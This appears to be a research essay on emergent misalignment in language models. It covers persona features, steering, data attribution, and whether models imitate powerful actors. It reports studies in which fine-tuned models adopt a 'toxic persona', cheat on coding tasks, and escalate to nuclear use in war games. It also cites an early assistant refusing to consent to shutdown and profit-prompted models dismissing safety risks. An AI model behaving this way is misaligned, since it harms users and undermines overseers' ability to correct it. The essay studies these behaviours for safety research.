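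An increase in a feature's activity doesn't show that the feature causes misalignment, so they also steered the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes. Steering with ten of the features strongly controlled misalignment without making the text incoherent. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is active mostly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

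Many of the other nine features concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or sarcastic lines in fiction. None of the descriptions mentions high office, fame or admirers, but nobody checked whether these features respond more to high-status villains than to low-status ones.

Wang and colleagues think the model learns such personas in pretraining, and fine-tuning strengthens them because they make the bad examples easier to predict. Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment, even though a grader's score conveys far less information than a full example of bad advice. This suggests the training draws on something the model already has. Reasoning models trained this way sometimes mentioned the persona in their written reasoning, for example as a "bad boy persona".

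The change is also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to about 0.1 percent. This is easier to explain if fine-tuning had only moved the Assistant toward a character the model had already learned than if it had rebuilt the model's values from scratch.

### Distance from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that harmful behavior spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data, and that the idea of an evil persona explains too little.

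To test this, Li and colleagues collected 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a model could answer harmfully. Before the harmful training, they recorded the model's internal activity on each prompt and measured its distance from the average activity on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harm. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always falls as distance grows. For models without the harmful training, it was −0.07. These figures overstate how well distance predicts any single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer that gave the best result.

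The format of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote some datasets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code. On average, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. The test questions were more like requests for advice, so this fits the idea that misalignment increases when questions resemble the training data.

They also compared the directions in the models' internal activity that separate harmful answers from harmless ones. In one model, the directions from training on medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 percent. If both datasets had strengthened a single evil persona, removing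 that direction should have lowered misalignment.

Finally, Li and colleagues told models to be evil without training them on insecure code. In these models, the correlation between distance and harm averaged only −0.08, compared with −0.75 in models trained on insecure code and tested on the same prompts. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a general switch to an evil persona. But the individual correlations behind the −0.08 average ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo, one of the models, the correlation was about the same whether the researchers had trained it on insecure code or told it to be evil.

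The two accounts can both be true if training changes a harmful persona and distance affects where that persona appears. Distance may also be a way to measure the similarity that *Story Imprinting* uses to explain the affinity effect. Neither account gives the wrongdoer's standing a separate role, but standing could still matter if it changes how the model represents the training data.

### How far a behavior spreads

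A study from November 2026 turned the spread of bad behavior into something that researchers can roughly predict. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the share of unsafe answers on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the share on another subject. The results lay close to a line of the form

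$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. For each pair of subjects, models of different sizes and from different companies fell on roughly the same line. Common ways of limiting what a model learns moved it along the line, so they reduced the spread only by weakening the learning itself.

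Changing which layers of the network could learn had a different effect. For medicine and home repairs, $\beta$ was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If $\alpha$ were −0.5 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical answers 84 percent of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 55 percent of the time in the first case and 45 percent in the second. The equation was less accurate for a model that the researchers had not used to fit the line, especially when predicting unsafe advice.

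The persona a model has during training also affects how widely the trained behavior spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 versions of two models, each to show one of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tasks, under one of 15 system prompts. They measured how much more often the behavior appeared under that prompt than under others. The further the prompt's persona was from the model's default persona, the more the behavior stayed confined to the prompt (a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other).

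Another experiment tested this by first training a playful persona to answer ordinary text like the default persona, which brought the two closer together. When the model then learned to cheat as the playful persona, it cheated just as often under other prompts as under the playful one. Without the initial training, it had cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under the playful prompt.

The "hierarchy" is between the default persona and all others, and doesn't involve social rank. The result resembles the affinity effect, since the Assistant adopts more from personas close to it. If a ruler or a pop star is further from the Assistant than a tutor is, habits the model learns while playing either should tend to stay in that role.

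### How coherent the persona is

The misaligned models often lack the single consistent character that the phrase "evil persona" suggests. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned AI 96 to 100 percent of the time, while those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one.

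All six versions behaved badly. When the researchers asked each question ten times and kept the most harmful answer, the versions that called themselves aligned were harmful on 65 to 97 percent of questions. When shown one of its own very harmful answers and an alternative, the insecure-code version picked its own as the more likely one only 14 percent of the time. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behavior without changing how the model describes itself.

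Costa and Vicente argue that harmful training also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart, an effect they call persona-model collapse. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave answers at the ends of the scale 19 percent of the time before training, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when the same character answered the same question again, though training on secure code also caused much of this inconsistency.

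If harmful training blurs the differences between characters in this way, testing a misaligned model may reveal little about the influence of rank. A model may have learned to distinguish a corrupt general from a corrupt private in pretraining, yet play both as the same crude villain after the harmful training. A researcher looking for an effect of rank should check that the model can still play the two differently.

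### Influence functions

Features show what changes inside a model, but not which documents the behavior came from. Researchers use data attribution to estimate that. The classic method uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how it would change if its training data included one more copy of a document.

Let $f(\theta)$ be a measurement of the model with parameters $\theta$, such as the log-probability of a particular reply, and $\mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$ the loss on a training document $z$. The influence of the document on the reply is

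$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

The minus sign reverses the gradient on the right to give the direction in which training on the document would push the parameters. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions that would sharply raise that loss. Multiplying by the gradient on the left then gives the amount by which the remaining push would raise the measurement. Dividing the result by the number of training documents gives the estimated effect of one extra copy of the document.

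Suppose a model has only two parameters, and raising either one makes a certain reply more likely by the same amount. $H$ is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. If document A pushes up the first parameter and document B pushes up the second just as hard, A's influence is 0.1 and B's is 1. The gradient comparison in the experiments on trust leaves out $H$, so it would rate the two documents equally.

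Computing the Hessian exactly is impossible for a large model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found an approximation fast enough for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They examined a reply in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said that it enjoyed living and learning.

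For the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert, and another described a day of chronic illness as an argument among parts of the body. These passages shared few words with the reply, but all were about wanting to go on living or stay with others. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing", and included one about the appointment of an Anglican bishop.

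The two passages share a theme, but Hal is a famous character and the man in the desert is not. Grosse and colleagues took their results as support for the idea that a model plays such roles by imitating similar behavior in its training data. They also found that influence was spread over many documents, so the top few give an incomplete picture. Fame could have added to Hal's influence through a frequency effect, by putting more copies and discussion of his story in the training data.

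This research is three years old, and its methods had large gaps. The researchers searched only part of the pretraining data and calculated influence using a pretrained model, although the refusal came from a fine-tuned one. Influence functions also estimate only small changes around a finished model, so they may miss what a document contributed early in training.

### Villains in a million web pages

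The most direct search for the documents behind emergent misalignment is *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers first fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked each model eight open questions, 30 times each, and counted an answer as misaligned if a grader scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, while models trained on good advice in the same fields almost never did.

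The researchers then compared the average activity of each feature in the two kinds of model:

$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{align}}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the average activity of feature $i$ over 44 test prompts. Comparing models trained on the same field removes most changes from learning about medicine or law. Harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get around a model's restrictions. It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the Assistant's own identity.

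They selected 126 promising features and steered the well-behaved models toward each one. Steering toward about a fifth of the features produced misalignment with at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. The table compares the results of steering toward the strongest feature in each model with those of harmful fine-tuning.

| Model | Misaligned after harmful training (%) | Strongest feature | Misaligned after steering (%) |
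|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27 | Propagandistic praise | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21–27 | Machiavellian strategist | 16 |

Steering toward randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment. Misaligned models often recovered when steered away from it. Moving Gemma 2 away from a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced its misalignment to about 1 percent, and strengthening a feature for the Assistant's role reduced Llama's from 23 to 2 percent.

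To find out what kind of text these features reflect, Vetter and colleagues ranked one million web documents from the Dolma 3 dataset by how strongly they activated 23 of the features. Many of the top documents were about dark fictional characters who manipulate and dominate others. Others were about coercion and control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who described the harm they did as self-defense. Mocking texts on many subjects activated the sarcasm features. Much of this material came from blogs, opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters.

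The ranking measures which documents activate a feature, not which ones created it. The makers of the four models have not published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues don't know whether the models were trained on these documents. The sample also contained equal numbers of documents on each of 24 topics, so it can't show how common villains are on the web or whether models learn more from villains than their share of the text would suggest.

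The researchers next tried to cause misalignment by fine-tuning the models on the documents themselves. They paired texts that activated three of the features with suitable user prompts and cleaned up the formatting, but kept the original content and tone. The fine-tuning mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32 percent of the time.

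They then had GPT-4o-mini use each document as inspiration for a new prompt and reply. Training Gemma 3 on 1,000 of these pairs made it misaligned 10.4 percent of the time, and under 10 percent of its answers were incoherent. The pairs also caused misalignment when the documents came from a feature of a different model. Relevant subject matter was therefore not enough. The examples also had to take the form of a user's request and a reply, or perhaps be in a language model's own style, and the experiment doesn't separate these two possibilities.

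The subject matter did contribute. At the same training settings, pairs inspired by random documents made Gemma 3 misaligned 4.0 percent of the time, compared with 10.4 percent for pairs inspired by the selected documents. For Gemma 2, the figures were 3.8 and 6.3 percent. Vetter and colleagues' claim that the selected content accounts for most of the effect therefore holds for Gemma 3 but not for Gemma 2, where the random documents produced more than half as much misalignment as the selected ones.

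Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link the Assistant's role to a persona the model learned in pretraining instead of teaching it a new one. If so, what a model has read about tyrants could have no visible effect on its behavior until later training, as happened with Ducky's dislike of friendships.

### Whether the wrongdoer's rank matters

Villains often have power but no one's esteem, which makes them dominant rather than prestigious. The features Vetter and colleagues found also mostly concern seeking power and control rather than already having them. The top documents included accounts of abusive husbands, who may terrorize their households but have no standing outside them.

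Fan pages complicate this a little, because people admire some villains as characters. A page about a popular villain may describe him with affection and list his triumphs, and a model could learn from it that people look up to him. A simple check would be to count how many of the top documents express admiration for the wrongdoer.

Similarity to the training examples explains the evidence better than prestige does. Misalignment is strongest on prompts that resemble the harmful data, and it roughly halves when the same content appears in a less similar format. The features behind it respond to characters who talk and act in harmful ways, whatever their status, and none of the explanations requires the model to represent who is admired.

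But none of these studies varies the wrongdoer's rank, so they don't rule out that rank has an effect. They vary the subject of the bad advice, its format, the model's persona during training and which layers are trained. An experimenter could test rank by fine-tuning one copy of a model on stories in which a hospital's chief physician gives subtly dangerous advice, and another on the same stories with a trainee giving the advice. *Story Imprinting* has already shown that the Assistant can pick up harmful habits from advisers in stories.

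If the chief physician had more influence, prestige would not be the only possible explanation. A trainee may give dangerous advice out of ignorance, but an expert who does so is more likely to mean harm. Suppose that 1 percent of advisers are malicious and give dangerous advice 90 percent of the time, while well-meaning physicians give it 1 percent of the time and well-meaning trainees 10 percent. After one piece of dangerous advice, the probability that the adviser is malicious is $0.009/(0.009 + 0.0099)$, or 48 percent, for the physician and $0.009/(0.009 + 0.099)$, or 8 percent, for the trainee. According to the persona selection model, the physician's stories should then do more harm even if nobody admires physicians.

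A result from Wang and colleagues hints at this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, perhaps because a subtle error looks more deliberate, though their grader also excluded as absurd some replies from models trained on obviously wrong advice. To avoid the problem, both advisers in the stories should have the same job and training, and only one should be admired, for something unrelated to medicine such as singing in a choir. Plotting both models on the line that Mukherjee and colleagues describe would then show whether admiration changes how well a model learns the bad advice, how far the harm spreads to other subjects, or neither.

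## What powerful actors do and what the text says about it

People who write about a powerful actor usually judge its behavior as well as record it. Suppose a treaty requires a large state to release a fixed amount of river water through a dam to its smaller neighbor. In a dry year, the large state closes the dam. Its foreign ministry publishes a statement, a news agency sends out a wire report (a short factual story for other outlets to print), and a critic writes a column.

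| Account | Conduct described | Judgment | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | The state kept the water its farmers needed | Lawful and responsible | Treaties bind, except when a state's own people would go thirsty |
| Wire report | The state closed the dam on Monday, although the treaty runs until 2040 | None | None |
| Critic | The state cut off its neighbor's water | A betrayal | States must keep treaties even when it costs them |

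If a model adopts any conduct described in its training text, it will learn to break agreements from all three accounts. If it adopts only conduct that the text endorses, it will learn to break them only from the ministry's account. If it adopts stated rules, it will mostly learn to keep agreements, even from the ministry's account, because the ministry defends the closure as an exception. Governments that break treaties seldom argue that treaties don't matter. A model could therefore train on thousands of pages about a great power's breaches and become more inclined to recommend keeping agreements.

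### The usual and the ideal

When a model gives a quick answer without reasoning, it tends to drift from what is usual toward what people would consider ideal. This is the theory of response sampling, which Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*. They ask a model separately for the average value of something, the ideal value, and the first number that comes to mind. If these are $C_a$, $C_i$ and $C_s$, the drift is

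$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{C_a - C_s}{C_a - C_i}$$

A drift of 0 means the quick answer equals the average, and a drift of 1 means it equals the ideal. For the number of lies a person tells in a week, GPT-4 gave an average of 8.46, an ideal of 0 and a quick answer of 3.5, so the drift was 0.59.

That figure comes from an early draft, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), in which GPT-4's quick answer was on the ideal side of the average for 24 of 36 questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 25 of the 36 quick answers were between 2 and 4, regardless of the question's scale. For example, GPT-4 gave 3.7 as the number of calories a person eats in a day. The ideal was often zero and the average well above 3, so an answer between 2 and 4 usually counts as drift toward the ideal. On the only question about states, the number of international conflicts a country has in a decade, the quick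 answer was further from the ideal than the average was.

Another experiment in the draft avoids this problem. The researchers gave GPT-4 a list of the hours 100 people spent each week on an invented hobby called glubbing. The mean was about 45. In one version, the prompt described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades to people who did more of it. In another, less was better. GPT-4 estimated the average correctly in both, but its quick answers averaged 46.7 hours when more was better and 36.5 when less was better. Without grades, its quick answers did not differ significantly from the average.

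The hours were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the value judgment in the prompt. But the prompt for healthy glubbing also included a recommendation from doctors, so GPT-4 may have been partly following advice. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from such judgments in training.

The researchers later found the drift across 500 real concepts and 15 models, according to their summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025). It was stronger in larger models and in post-trained models. They leave open how much of a model's sense of the ideal comes from pretraining.

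Suppose that states honor 70 percent of their water treaties in dry years, while nearly everyone who writes about the subject thinks they should honor all of them. With a drift of 0.5, a model's quick estimate would be 85 percent, halfway between the actual rate and the ideal. One more closed dam slightly lowers the actual rate. The ministry's statement could also change the estimate if it changes what the model treats as ideal.

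Post-training may also pull models toward how people are supposed to behave. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. The base models predicted these decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In single-round games, the post-trained models were the better predictors by about four to one.

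Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts predictions from what people do toward what people endorse. In long games people bluff and retaliate, and a model trained to give agreeable answers may underestimate how much they do so. But the study's term for what people endorse, "normative", also covers what game theory recommends. In the single-round games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, that means betraying the other player, which few people would approve of. Post-training may therefore have made the models rely more on textbook solutions as well as on what people approve of.

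### Wording that changes a model's stance

A more direct test is to train models on differently worded accounts of the same events. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) did this in *Assert, don't describe*, using short passages about animals. They tested ten features of writing, each with 100 pairs of passages that differed only in that feature. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the passages that had it and another copy on the passages that didn't.

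They then gave each copy 50 questions with two possible answers. One answer favored animal welfare, and the other used nearly the same vocabulary and acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. A model's score is the difference between the two answers' average log-probability per token. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature.

| Feature | Example of the contrast | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
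|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "conclusively confirmed" or "preliminary" | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | a "moral duty" or a "protocol" to free trapped animals | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Evaluation | an "impressive" rescue or one within the standard time | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Severe harm | a bleeding animal or an unhurt one | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Concrete detail | claws scraping on metal or "movement" | −0.064 | −0.072 |
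| Hedging | an animal "possibly" trapped or one that is trapped | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Evaluation is the feature closest to what the ministry adds to the wire report. Passages that praised someone's conduct changed the smaller model's stance more than neutral accounts did, but the effect on the larger model was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence is stronger for moral vocabulary, which the critic uses, because its effect was significant in both models.

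The models favored protecting animals more as the suffering in the passages got worse. This suggests that describing a bad event doesn't necessarily make a model more accepting of it. A wire report about the neighbor's ruined crops might likewise make a model more opposed to closing the dam, even if the report doesn't criticize the closure.

Brazilek and Dunn advise writers to assert a position instead of describing a scene. Their results only partly support this advice. Their example of certainty is a factual claim that sensors have confirmed the presence of an animal, not a moral position. Certainty had the largest effect on Llama but almost none on Mistral.

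Before any fine-tuning, both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's score started at 0.774, rose to 0.891 after fine-tuning on the passages with moral vocabulary, and fell to about 0.72 after fine-tuning on the procedural ones. So part of the difference came from neutral text weakening a stance the model already had. The study also did not test passages defending a harmful practice against passages condemning it, which would be necessary to compare the influence of the ministry with that of the critic.

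### Wikipedia edits about companies

An earlier study appears to favor concrete description. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) examined 125 edits in which volunteers added information about animal welfare to Wikipedia, many on pages about restaurants and supermarkets. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on text from the edits and an equal number of random Wikipedia passages. They then used MAGIC, a method that works backward through a training run, to estimate how much removing each document would have changed the result.

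In each of five training runs, the ten most influential documents for 80 queries about animal welfare, such as a supermarket's policy on it, were all volunteers' edits. For 90 other queries about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, four to six of the top ten were volunteers' edits, about as many as expected by chance.

The edits that most consistently ranked near the top contained specific commitments, policies or criticism. One described a restaurant group's promise to phase out eggs from caged hens and a charity's complaint about the group's slow progress. Another covered a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. Scorecard ratings and politicians' brief statements of their position did not consistently rank near the top.

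This contrast only describes the ranking, since the researchers did not compare matched passages. The queries often asked about a particular company's policy, so a passage describing that policy was bound to help. MAGIC also measured how well the model predicted text, and a model can predict both a company's promise and criticism of it without endorsing either.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Concrete reports may teach a model what an actor did, while moral language has more effect on the model's own stance. In the dam example, the wire report might be the best guide to what the state will do next, but affect the Assistant's advice less than the critic's column does.

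Text can also endorse a practice without stating any rule. For *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) generated documents in which respected institutions routinely consider animal welfare and get better results, with no instruction to care about animals. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 3,000 of these documents scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on compassionate answers to questions. A ministry could similarly endorse the dam by publishing reports of record harvests after it closed.

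Brazilek and Tidmarsh add that appeals to trusted institutions were "especially effective", but they give no figures for this in describing their method. Their remark is the closest any of these studies comes to evidence of prestige bias. Slocum and colleagues found that credible names made little difference to factual beliefs, though values could work differently. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents also claimed that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals, which could have influenced the Assistant directly. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers, and their advantage over the answers disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

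### Models as heads of state

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cast GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

No state has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, so the models were not copying what real leaders have done. Payne suggests that the models may have drawn on Cold War writing about strategy, much of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and that they may lack the fear that restrains people. He tested neither explanation. He also cites a 2024 study in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This is further evidence that models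 don't simply reproduce the choices of people in such positions.

The prompts may explain much of this behavior. Payne gave each leader a personality, and one leader had a high tolerance for risk. Some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that warning when it threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

GPT-5.2 also escalated further in games with a deadline than in games without one, although it played a national leader in both. Its median peak was 900 with a deadline and 175 without, on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. The games with deadlines had different storylines, however, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

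Models given the same role behaved differently. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using nuclear weapons, whereas Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats within 16. Payne thinks post-training made GPT-5.2 more restrained, but he could not check this from outside OpenAI.

A simulated dispute over Greenland is closer to the case of the broken treaty. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that the escalation rate across eight models rose from 10.7 to 28.6 percent when the scenario emphasized coercion. In one game, Mistral Large 3 played the United States and cited international norms to justify its coercive actions. The ministry similarly appeals to the law when it closes the dam. A model playing a powerful state can therefore produce this kind of justification along with the coercion.

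### Models in companies

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the effect of goals. Eight models acted as a financial operations assistant at a fictional manufacturer and reviewed documents with ambiguous warning signs, such as a rise in workplace accidents that a safety coordinator considered unimportant. The role stayed the same across 3,600 trials, but only some prompts included an instruction to maximize profitability.

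With the profit goal, the models dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more often. They recommended informing the board in 60.5 percent of trials, down from 74.4 percent. The effect occurred even without an executive role or a famous company. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did not shift at all.

A follow-up with four of the models compared different goals. The profit goal increased dismissals by 8.3 points, while a safety goal increased them by 0.6 points, which could have been due to chance. The paper concludes that the direction of the goal causes the effect. But an instruction to use sound business judgment, which doesn't favor profit over safety, increased dismissals by 7.2 points. Perhaps many kinds of business language lead a model to reason as managers often do in its training text. In that case, the literature about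 companies would matter as well as the goal.

Many corporate simulations can't separate these causes because their prompts give the company its goal. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulation of a society with laws, companies and workers, the company's prompt makes maximizing capital and long-term profit its "sole mission". If that company underpaid its workers, the prompt alone could explain it.

Casting a model as an executive doesn't always make it bold. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tests how models in executive roles allocate an invented company's resources, and mentions a "conservative default" among their biases. It doesn't compare the models with human executives, so it can't show whether human executives are bolder.

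Executives' words may also be a poor guide for a model. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) built simulated executives from the communications of real CEOs. The simulations behaved most consistently when researchers gave the model only moral traits derived from those communications, and adding the text itself made their behavior noisier.

### Whether rank matters

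None of these simulations compares a high-ranking role with a low-ranking one in the same situation. Both players in Payne's games lead superpowers, and every model in So's main experiment has the same modest job. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier war game in which models ran eight countries with distinct identities and histories. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, with no predictable pattern. Even if there had been a pattern, it would have been hard to attribute to rank, because the countries differed in much more than power.

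A better test would use two invented countries, a great power and a minor state, with the same dam, treaty and drought. The prompt would give the leader no goal, deadline or personality. If models closed the dam more often as the great power, they would have linked the role to a way of acting. Even then, the result would show how a model plays a powerful leader, not how the Assistant behaves by default.

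### Which norms of the powerful a model could absorb

The claim that models absorb the norms of the powerful could refer to what powerful actors do, what they say they believe, or what others think they should do. For example, a company may promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens and then miss its deadline. A model that learned its norms from the company's conduct would treat such promises as optional, while one that learned them from the company's stated principles or its critics' standards would recommend keeping them.

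There is little evidence that models adopt conduct simply because powerful actors engage in it. Training on moral language shifts a model's stance more than training on neutral accounts does, and descriptions of harm can strengthen a model's opposition to that harm. Power should therefore make imitation most likely when it lets an actor control how others describe its behavior, as when a government fills the web with its own account. Fame can make imitation less likely, because a great power's violations attract far more critics than a small town's.

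A model might also learn the excuses that powerful actors use. The ministry's exception for a state whose people would go thirsty could apply to anyone, including a user who wants to back out of a contract in a bad year. If training on such statements made the Assistant more willing to accept hardship as a reason for breaking an agreement, the state would have influenced the Assistant without arguing against keeping agreements.

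An experimenter could test for prestige bias by training models on the three accounts of the dam, each in two versions. One version would mention that people around the world admire the state for its universities, and the other that few people abroad know much about it. The Assistant would then advise users on unrelated agreements that had become burdensome. If it recommended breaking them 20 percent of the time after training on the ministry's accounts and 10 percent after the wire reports, with no difference between versions, that would show an effect of endorsement but not of admiration. If models have a prestige bias, they should recommend breaking agreements more often after reading about the admired state, even in the wire reports, where nobody judges the closure.
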